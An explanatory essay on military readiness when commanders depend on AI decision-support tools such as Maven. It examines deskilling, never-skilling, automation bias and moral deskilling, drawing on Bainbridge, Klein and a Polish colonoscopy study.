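# Military readiness when commanders depend on AI to make decisions

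## What do AI tools now do for military commanders?

Military readiness is a force's ability to carry out its assigned missions when its government calls on it, including when its tools fail. Armed forces now rely on AI decision-support systems, which analyse data, rank options or recommend actions while a person makes the decision. Officers use them to find targets, sort intelligence and draft plans. The worry is that after years of such use, commanders and their staff might be unable to make a complex assessment on their own, and might discover this when the network is jammed or the enemy does something unforeseen. No published study appears to have tracked, over years of AI use, how well commanders make judgments without the tools. Anyone assessing the risk therefore has to rely on evidence from other professions, scattered military evidence, and reasoning about which parts of the job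 have moved from people to software.

### Commanders, staffs and the planning process

A commander has authority over a force and is responsible for what it does. A commander's decisions include what the force should try to achieve, where to put most of its strength, how much risk to accept and which targets to strike. Nobody in charge of more than a small unit can take in everything these decisions depend on, so a staff of officers and soldiers collects information, analyses it and prepares plans. The Department of the Army's *FM 101-5* (1997), an American manual on staff work, lists duties that all staff officers share, which include advising the commander, making recommendations and maintaining "estimates". These are running assessments of what the situation allows from the viewpoint of one speciality, such as intelligence or supply.

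Armies teach their staffs to plan in a set order. The US Army calls its version the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a reference page that draws on the Army's planning manual, describes it as a way to analyse a mission, develop and compare courses of action, select the best one and produce an order. For example, the staff of a brigade ordered to seize a river crossing first works out what the higher headquarters wants and by when. It then studies the enemy, the ground and the brigade's own strength. It develops a few options, such as a direct assault and a crossing further upstream, and compares them, usually after playing each one through against the enemy's likely reaction. The commander decides, and the staff writes the orders that tell each battalion what to do. The Army counts seven steps because it separates the playing-through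 from the comparison. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in its handbook that when a staff does not know the steps well, errors from the early ones cause more and more trouble as planning goes on.

AI now assists most of these steps, though to very different degrees. It helps most with analysing the situation, because software can search imagery and reports faster than any staff. For developing options, a Pentagon spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* describes software that sifts libraries of intelligence reports and drafts summaries or possible courses of action. To help compare options, software can rank the aircraft available for a given strike, a much narrower task than weighing two ways across a river. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says such systems can also write and send formatted orders automatically. For the first step,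 understanding the mission, public sources describe little beyond general chatbots that officers can use to digest documents. A person still makes the decision, and Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target (Defense One, 2026).

Nearly all the well-documented help that commanders get from AI is with targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied two other jobs: supplying artillery units with ammunition and planning the daily schedule of air sorties, which takes 72 hours of lead time. They found large possible savings in both. But in July 2026 the tools they proposed did not exist, and the main obstacle was that much of the data was in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself.

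### How a target moves through Maven

The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to analyze drone video with software. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* includes a transcript of the talk.

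When a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a road, the video arrives in Maven alongside satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the installation at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. An image-recognition model detects the launcher and draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. In Stanley's demonstration, three mouse clicks then turn the detection into a proposed target on a shared board, where each column represents a stage of decision. Staff must decide whether the object is a lawful target and how it ranks against other targets.

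The software next proposes what to strike the target with, ranking the aircraft or launchers in the area by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval by the commander or someone with the commander's delegated authority. The order then reaches the firing unit, and analysts use new footage to judge the damage. Stanley, who runs the programme and was speaking at its supplier's event, said this sequence once took hours, with people moving detections between eight or nine systems. Still, Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, gives a similar account after months of interviews and a visit to an exercise, describing the older process as manual at every stage, from collecting data to matching munitions and granting permission.

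In a planned campaign, staff do not find most targets one by one like this. Defense One describes how Central Command's plans directorate turns a database of targets into a war plan, which the operations directorate then uses to write daily orders for air units. Maven shortens some of these stages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, has said AI helps planners do in seconds what used to take hours or days.

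How much a human still does depends on how a force sets up the system. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations with the company in May 2026, that a military can automate the chain to the point where an operator approves the target and software connects everything from sensor to weapon. In one example, the pilot's only role would be to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Software also handles smaller checks. An officer on NATO's Maven team explained in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that a country can tag an image "not for targeting", and the system will keep it out of the targeting screens. That is surely safer than relying on tired people to remember the restriction, but it also means they no longer have to remember it.

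### What each kind of software replaces

Maven combines image recognition, data fusion and language models. Each takes over a different piece of human work, so a staff could come to depend on one while still being able to do the other work itself.

Image recognition models now scan imagery in place of human analysts. A model learns from labelled pictures what a truck or a radar looks like from above, and marks anything similar. The volume of imagery makes some help of this kind hard to avoid. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. The skill at risk is the ability to notice a camouflage net or a decoy by eye. Soldiers can sometimes spot the models' limits. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed a detection algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers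 to improve it. They could do this because they knew what the algorithm should have been finding.

Data fusion replaces the work of collecting and cross-referencing data. It puts feeds in incompatible formats onto one map, so that a radar contact and a photograph of the same vehicle appear together. Much of this is ordinary data engineering with little AI, yet it may save more time than the more advanced parts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Stanley gives a similar account of why the project disappointed at first, retold in the technology publication Pirate Wires. The first image models could detect cars and people well enough, but their output went to headquarters that ran on whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper and email, and little improved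 until those procedures changed.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take over reading, summarising and drafting from people, and they are the AI tools that come closest to what a commander does. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), users can ask for target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank the targets by importance and get new lists once damage reports come in. Anthropic's Claude did this work until the Pentagon removed it in 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official on how Maven users like the OpenAI and xAI models they now have. One anonymous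 official estimated that language models brought a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

A more reliable figure, and the one defence writers repeat most, concerns staffing. Probasco found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The comparison is between an exercise and a real war, and other technology changed in the two decades between them, so Maven can't be credited with the whole hundredfold difference. Even a fraction of it would matter for readiness. If the system went down, 20 experts with perfect skills would still face a job that once took the Army more than 2,000 people. That shortfall is a *capacity gap*, meaning work a headquarters cannot do without the tool because it has too few people.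 A *skill gap* is work it cannot do because its people no longer know how. More training can close a skill gap but would only slightly reduce a capacity gap.

### How far use has spread

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, produced the first public figures on these tools' use in a large war. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, and Stanley has credited Maven with a part in the whole effort. Neither total separates the targets the software found from those it only ranked or displayed. The pace of strikes also depends on which aircraft and missiles are within reach and on any target lists planners have already prepared. The Pentagon declined to give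 Breaking Defense specific examples of what the tools had produced in the conflict.

It did release usage figures. Activity rose 89 percent from one month to the next on Maven's classified side and 38 percent on its unclassified side. Peak daily use in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes, rose 4,425 percent, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached some 20 billion. Breaking Defense says a heavy civilian user goes through up to 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak matches the daily use of about 80,000 such people. Token counts are a poor measure of reliance, though, because a few automated agents can use enormous numbers of tokens, while an officer who accepts one crucial recommendation without checking it uses very few.

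Counts of users have a similar weakness, because they can include people who have accounts but don't use them regularly. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes Rear Admiral Liam Hulin as saying that Central Command's region had 13,000 accounts and 2,500 regular users, people who logged in at least a few times a week.

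In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, from September 2026, Stanley says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that his office is extending it to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. This replacement matters for dependence because staffs stop practising on the older systems once they are gone. The Marine Corps has gone furthest in making access routine. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that, under an order in force since 1 October 2026, commands must provide accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon. The Marines also require units to file situation reports through an app housed in Maven.

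Outside Maven, the Pentagon offers commercial chatbots on a platform called GenAI.mil, which it plans to make available to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Adoption depends partly on what superiors want. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring a product into the office unless it had been through AI at least once.

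NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to an August notice (NATO, 2026), though NATO's military headquarters had already announced the milestone on 30 June. SIGNAL Media reports that it has more than 10,000 users. Other armed forces have their own systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic tools, which all differ in design and are mostly for targeting. The public knows much less about how staffs use these other systems.

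### What losing the ability would mean

"Losing the capacity to decide" can mean several problems with different remedies. The baseline for all of them is *unaided performance*, how well a person or staff does a task with the AI tool switched off. An instructor could measure it by giving an intelligence section a day of drone video without the detection software and counting the vehicles it misses. Readiness includes performance both with and without the tool. A headquarters that can direct a hundred strikes a day through Maven, but five by map and radio, is ready for only some missions.

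An artillery officer who used to match guns to targets from experience might, after four years of accepting the top entry on a ranked list, do the matching slowly and badly. This is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. A younger colleague may suffer from *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire the skill at all because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Staff colleges are the obvious place to look for never-skilling. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, reports that the US Army's Command and General Staff College plans to put Maven into the core course for mid-career officers, so that graduates arrive in their units already proficient. That aim is sensible, and students would fail to learn unaided planning only if instructors stopped making them plan with the software off.

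*Skill decay* is a broader term. It means a measurable fall in performance after a period without practice, whatever the cause. A reserve staff that has not planned an operation for a year may well do worse on its next exercise even if it uses no AI. A falling test score alone therefore does not show that an AI tool caused the decline. An evaluator would also need to know what the staff had been doing between tests and how a similar staff without the tool had performed.

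*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect even a fully skilled officer on the first day of using a system. For example, a targeting officer might approve a strike on a building because the system lists it as part of a military base, though a recent photograph on the same screen shows a playground. The American strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 170 people, resembles this example. The school had once belonged to an adjoining base, and US intelligence maps did not show that its use had changed. Defense One interprets the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than humans can check it. However, officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the likely cause and new technology an unlikely one, and Klare calls AI's role unclear. The strike is therefore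 weak evidence that automation bias has caused such a mistake.

These conditions are all matters of degree. A commander who loses Maven can still decide, but more slowly, less well and about fewer things at once. The loss would also affect some tasks more than others. An analyst may forget how to reconcile a radar track with a photograph by hand but still judge shrewdly whether the enemy is bluffing. CSET, in a review of the limits of decision-support systems, holds that no system can fully remove the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do, so commanders must still use their own judgment on such questions even when the tools work.

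Use of AI tools varies by person as well as by task. Colonel Arnel David, who leads NATO's rollout of Maven, complains in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals have embraced it while officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint. He calls their attitude dangerous, and he may be right in a fast war, but they are also the officers in his headquarters who are still in practice at working without Maven.

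In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, distinguishes intelligence from judgment. He defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information, and he thinks judgment becomes more important as machines make intelligence plentiful. The distinction suggests that software could organise information while commanders make the judgments, but this works only if officers can develop and keep good judgment without doing much of the organising themselves.

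## How could using a tool weaken the ability to decide without it?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation can weaken the skills of the people who supervise it. It describes industrial plants where computers handled routine control and human operators took over when something went wrong. Operators need more skill than usual at those moments, because the plant is usually behaving oddly, but they have spent the ordinary days watching a screen. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. She argues that an expert who has only monitored a process for long enough may control it like a beginner.

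She thought mental skills were just as vulnerable. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn to deal with unfamiliar faults only by trying things and seeing whether they work. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do this. A brigade staff that lost its software in mid-battle might be out of practice at tracking enemy units on a paper map. It might also have followed the battle too loosely to know where those units were an hour ago, and practicing with maps would not fix that.

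An intelligence captain who uses software to draft the daily assessment of the enemy might become worse at writing one alone. If the drafts are good, the captain would edit them instead of writing from scratch, read fewer raw reports and make fewer predictions that could turn out wrong. Over a few years, nobody would notice the decline because nobody would ask for an assessment written without the software. It may first show when the network fails during an attempted enemy deception and the commander wants an assessment within the hour.

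Bainbridge's evidence came from plant operators and pilots, and much of her paper is reasoning rather than measurement. Her argument also matters only where a person will have to take over. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The Navy would lose little if they forgot how to do it by hand. Staff work is different because planners expect people to step in. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* favours small staffs built around AI but still calls for human experts who can take control if networks fail.

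### How experienced commanders decide

Whether Bainbridge's argument applies to command depends on how commanders make decisions. Army manuals have long taught officers to list options, score them against criteria and choose the one with the best score. Gary Klein, a research psychologist working under an Army contract, found that experienced people hardly ever do this. *Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) draws on more than 150 experienced decision-makers and 450 decisions. His team studied tank platoon leaders and Army battle commanders, as well as civilians such as fire commanders and paramedics.

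In his alternative, the *recognition-primed decision* model, a commander recognises a situation as a familiar type and so knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do. The commander then imagines carrying out the usual action in the current situation, adjusts it if it would nearly work, moves on to the next most typical action if it would fail, and orders the first one that would work. If events contradict what the commander expected, the commander reconsiders what kind of situation it is.

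Klein's team watched a brigade staff do much the same in a five-hour exercise. The operations officer wanted to mine a wooded choke point and shell the enemy as they slowed down. Colleagues objected that observers could not call in artillery there, and that the scatterable mines someone had suggested would not work among trees. He thought of open ground only after these objections, and he chose it. The staff made 27 decisions, about 20 of them in under a minute, and showed signs of comparing options side by side in just one.

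Experts deliberated more about what was happening, while novices deliberated more about which response to choose. Even in unusual incidents, experienced people made roughly 50 to 80 percent of their decisions by recognition, while the rate for novices could drop to 40 percent.

These observations include real soldiers, but they show how experienced people decide more than how well they decide. As evidence of quality, Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, cites chess, where the first moves that occurred to players were much better than chance. He also accepts that pattern matching sometimes produces flawed options, which is why it matters to imagine how an option would play out. An officer who has seen few cases will be worse at both, because he or she has fewer patterns to match and less idea of what could go wrong.

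### What an AI draft removes

Klein's advice on training suggests that people learn the patterns through practice. He wanted trainees to work through a wide variety of real cases, see how they turned out and get feedback on how they had reached their decisions. So an officer needs to size up a situation, commit to a view and then find out whether it was right.

Suppose a captain is helping to plan a river crossing in an exercise. Without AI, the captain reads the reports, guesses where the enemy's reserve is and proposes a crossing site. An engineer explains that the bank there is too steep for vehicles, and after the exercise the captain learns that the reserve was somewhere else. With AI, the captain starts from a summary and three workable sites. The staff can still play the plan through and review it afterwards, but the captain no longer reads the reports, makes a first guess or feels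 the embarrassment of proposing a bad site. The captain may have remembered that embarrassment longer than the rest of the exercise.

Research on memory suggested that people remember material better the more they have to think about its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display screen so clear that they barely had to think. In an article for the Australian Army, David Guthrie calls this effort "productive struggle" and warns that staffs could become validators instead of thinkers. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that officers who work out a decision from military doctrine have to reconstruct the circumstances for themselves, a step they can skip if they ask a chatbot for a yes or no.

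A draft can also hide choices. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes software that filters out the alternatives before a commander sees any. Talbert distinguishes this "triage trap" from automation bias, where the alternatives are at least visible. Talbert is mainly concerned with bad strikes, but filtering would also affect learning, since officers get no practice at weighing options they never see.

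In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe an AI system that was already tasked with building courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. It is less clear how common such work has become. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that someone observing the Pentagon's staff officers would hardly notice a revolution in white-collar work.

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil*, roughly "glance", for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (November 2026), Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability through education, operational experience and repeated independent judgment, and that AI is gradually replacing the conditions in which they do so. Major Arthur Athens of the US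 Marine Corps had already used Klein's model to explain the term in a monograph, *Unravelling the Mystery of Coup d'Oeil*. His explanation helps because it describes what sounds like genius as a stock of cases that an officer either has or lacks.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat claim that using AI weakens officers' judgment, but their evidence does not fully support this. They cite research on automation bias, which affects fully skilled officers too. Showing that judgment declines would require testing the same officers over time.

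The argument also assumes that the old way of working taught officers to judge, but there is reason to doubt that it always did. Klein called many staff exercises a charade, in which subordinates who already had a favourite filled out the list with options they had rejected. In ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, a former officer recalls an unwritten rule that the staff presented its preferred option in the middle. The battalion commander once chose the outlandish option instead, hoping to surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in the field. If software now writes the filler options, officers lose little. An AI draft does harm only where it replaces real assessment, or where officers see it before they have tried the problem themselves.

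### Four ways to lose the ability

An experienced officer can lose a skill by not using it. This loss, called deskilling, is probably the easiest kind to prevent, because practice can maintain the skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator time if that was impractical. She also knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them. Armed forces can order people to practise, and Kahn thinks their control over training could put them ahead of private companies in managing AI's risks. To prevent deskilling, though, the practice would have to cover the hard parts of the job and come often enough, and nobody has worked out how often that is for a brigade staff.

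Never-skilling is more serious than losing a skill, because a refresher course can't restore what an officer never learned. An officer who has only edited AI drafts might not know which parts of the work are difficult. The damage could be greatest in an unforeseen situation. Recognition works when a case resembles earlier ones, but Klein says that novices, and veterans facing something new, do better when they compare options slowly and explicitly. *The 7-Step Model*, a study of the US Army's planning process, notes that promotion keeps putting officers into unfamiliar jobs, and recommends that the Army keep teaching junior leaders the full deliberate method. That method is the part of planning that language models can draft most easily, so officers could lose practice in it just when promotion makes them beginners again. Junior officers could avoid this by finishing their own plan before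 looking at the software's.

Officers might also lose the ability to check what the software gives them. Bainbridge thought that supervising a computer could be impossible. If an organisation installs one because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether a result looks acceptable, and even that takes knowledge of the work. In a training exercise that Talbert took part in, software tracking a man through a hotel's cameras lost him when he left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise. After another sensor suggested he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his walk, which someone who had never learned to read video could not have done.

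However, officers may keep the skill to check a decision longer than the skill to make one. An officer who could no longer find the best crossing site might still notice that the proposed one has no road leading to it. But officers may also become less willing to check. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that when a system performs well, its users question it less and drift from making decisions to supervising them. They offer no data, but Bainbridge had also warned that operators will not monitor a system closely once it has worked well for a long time.

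Finally, a staff could lose some of its ability to work as a team. In the mine-laying exercise, the plan improved because one officer knew about artillery observers, another knew about mines, and both spoke up. Officers learn from such arguments what their colleagues know and whose doubts deserve attention. If they each put questions to a chatbot and paste the answers into a shared document, the plan may be just as good, but they will have learned less about one another. If the chatbot went down during a crisis, they would have to start working as a team then. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that people who rely on the same models may come to share the same blind spots. This part of the case is the most speculative because it depends on how staffs use the tools. A staff that met to criticize an AI draft might argue more than it used to.

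### Moral judgment needs practice too

Commanders also decide whom their forces may kill and what risk to civilians is acceptable. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn to make such judgments well through repeated practice, as with other skills. Her paper *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) warns that automation could cause a "moral deskilling" of the military profession. She thinks the risk remains significant even where rules keep a human "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises the system and can intervene. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she treats moral skills as a prerequisite for practical wisdom, though she also believes that technology could strengthen these skills.

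Suppose an officer must decide whether to strike a command post next to an occupied house. Without software, the officer has to find out who might be inside, ask whether the attack could wait until night and decide whether the target is worth the danger. If software supplies a casualty estimate and the officer only checks that it falls below a set limit, the officer approves the strike with hardly any practice in making these judgments. Vallor's argument would fail here only if officers kept asking the harder questions after seeing the estimate. Some surely would, particularly if their commanders expected them to explain their reasoning.

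Other philosophers dispute where the danger lies. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. On this view, retraining the officer in the example would achieve little if the headquarters no longer had lawyers, time or a procedure for raising doubts. Rebera and Wood (2025) hold that martial virtues still matter a great deal in war and cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. That is a fair objection to the claim that new weapons make virtue obsolete. But a pilot who watches a target and decides whether to attack still practises moral judgment, so the Ukrainian example is less reassuring about officers who approve entries on a list. These arguments are philosophical, and none of these works measures soldiers' moral judgment before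 and after automation.

### Why an institution might notice late

Armies can't hire a brigade commander from outside, so officers carry any gap in their junior training up through the ranks. For example, a lieutenant who joins in 2026 might work on staffs as a captain and a major, then take command of a brigade in the late 2040s. The timing varies between careers, but the order of events would be similar in most armies.

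In 2026 this lieutenant's superiors are people who learned to plan without AI. They can recognise a poor draft, explain what is wrong with it and take over if the system fails, so their headquarters does well with the tools and passes its exercises without them. By the late 2040s they have retired. The new brigade commander may never have planned an operation unaided, and the majors on the staff, who joined in the 2030s, know even less about how it was done. The instructors at the staff college come from the same generations. Former manual operators supervised the first automated industrial plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later operators to have. For the same reason, good results from AI-equipped staffs today can't show how such staffs will perform once everyone who trained without AI has left.

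The delay would do less harm if armed forces regularly tested junior officers without the tools, because the gap would show up within a few years instead of twenty. A war with frequent outages would also expose the gap, but with much worse consequences. Twenty years is a long time in AI, so by the 2040s the tools may be so capable and so hard to disrupt that unaided planning will matter about as much as celestial navigation does to most sailors. A military that relied on this happening would risk being wrong about how well its networks withstand disruption, as well as about how capable its software becomes.

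Emelia Probasco, who studied the 18th Airborne Corps' use of Maven, wrote about the danger to the military as an institution in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published on 20 August 2026. She discusses how growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgment as the Pentagon builds more capable systems into operations and training.

Budget cuts, as well as habits of relying on AI, could weaken a force's ability to decide without it. If leaders expect AI to save labour, they may cut staff posts, perhaps before anyone has shown that the savings are real. The force would immediately have fewer people to do the work if the AI were unavailable. Skills would decline more slowly, since future commanders get much of their practice in junior staff posts. Cuts are also harder to reverse than bad habits, because a commander can switch off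 the software for a week of training but can't quickly replace a dozen experienced majors.

So far there is little sign that the Pentagon plans cuts on that scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, found no Defense Department statement that it intends to use AI to shrink the armed forces overall. The briefing says some headquarters, logistics and support organisations might manage with fewer people, but it expects any reductions to be local and partly offset by new jobs in cyber defence, data management and the monitoring of algorithms. Even if the total stayed the same, replacing a headquarters' planners with data specialists could still do harm. A CSIS study of AI-enabled staffs found that smaller ones produced better options more quickly than large traditional ones. The study calls for those staffs to include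 people who can verify the software's advice, but the posts that look easiest to cut may be the ones where such people learn the work.

### What happens to the time saved

AI could instead strengthen officers' ability to decide without it if it gave them more time for difficult practice. A staff that no longer spends its days copying data between systems could plan five operations in a training week instead of one, against a cleverer opponent, and see how each turned out. By Klein's account, such variety builds expertise. Maven's first director recalled analysts who spent nearly all their time gathering data, and few of them can have learned much about the enemy that way. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that organisations might use the saved time for training.

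People don't always use the effort a tool saves them to think, though. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots reported planning in less depth with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. When the aircraft had an emergency, they reported more planning with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. AI might similarly help staff officers think about the problems it leaves to them, but discourage them from thinking about those it seems to have covered.

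Commanders would also have to protect the time that a tool saves. Talbert observes that military measures of success reward speed and none reward deliberation, so a headquarters that saves three hours on a plan may well get a second plan to write. Bainbridge's final irony is that the automated systems that work best and rarely need a human may require the most spending on human training, because their operators get almost no practice on the job. A general would find that money hard to justify when the system had not failed in years.

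## What happens to civilian professionals when their AI help is removed?

The simplest way to test whether AI weakens people's own abilities is to let them work with it for a while, then remove it and see how they perform. Researchers have tried this with doctors, programmers, students and paid volunteers. Applying the results to commanders requires inference, which is safest when the people studied were experts before the AI arrived, as nearly all of today's commanders were.

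The closest civilian match is colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the video, much as Maven draws a box around a missile launcher. An endoscopist's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates go with better prevention of bowel cancer, so a drop matters to patients.

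### Experienced doctors at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. The clinics used the software on some days but not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to allow time for the doctors to get used to the tool.

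Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The margin of error on that six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The rate fell at all four clinics, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called it the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in this field.

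Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors in their study less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. On this explanation, the doctors in their study had lost a habit of searching. It is hard to believe that they forgot what an adenoma looks like in three months, since they had 28 years of practice and were still doing almost half of their examinations without help. They could presumably regain a habit faster than a skill, but that would help little if an imagery analyst's detection software failed for six hours in the middle of a battle.

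### The objections

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over but in 15 percent of younger ones. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate. The researchers adjusted for both age and sex, but they grouped age only by whether patients were under 60 or not.

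A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Nobody knows how those extra patients differed from the earlier ones, and for more than a third of all patients the researchers did not know the reason for the examination.

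The problem looks worse because even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may also have weakened unaided doctors in other trials, which would make the software look more helpful than it is. But if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, that would also have lowered the doctors' detection rates, both with and without AI.

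The study also included only 19 doctors, and a few of them account for most of the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a drop small enough to be chance. The women's drop makes up about two-thirds of the missing detections, which probably reflects how much the total depends on a few people rather than a difference between women and men. The clinic with the highest starting rate, almost 40 percent, also lost 12 percentage points. Groups that score unusually well in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, which statisticians call regression to the mean, and the researchers accept that it could explain some of the large drops.

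Other measures of the doctors' work did not clearly decline. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found eight cancers after the AI arrived, compared with six before. In their review of how AI affects human judgment, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The steady rate of advanced adenomas supports their view, but the whole study included only about 90 of these, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The total number of adenomas per examination supports their view less, since it fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20 percent narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was proportionally about the same as the drop in the main measure.

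The researchers also had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Shorter inspections would have suggested carelessness, while a lower detection rate in inspections of the same length would have looked more like a loss of skill.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the numbers but dispute what they mean, describing the change as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the automation is absent or misleading. That condition for safety is much harder for an army to meet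 than for a hospital, because an army's enemies will try to make its automation fail.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Budzyń and two colleagues largely agreed in their reply to the letters, describing the study as meant to generate hypotheses and asking for rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real. That seems the right way to read it. The study is a good reason to test military analysts without their software, but its six-point fall is not a sound basis for forecasting how much they will forget.

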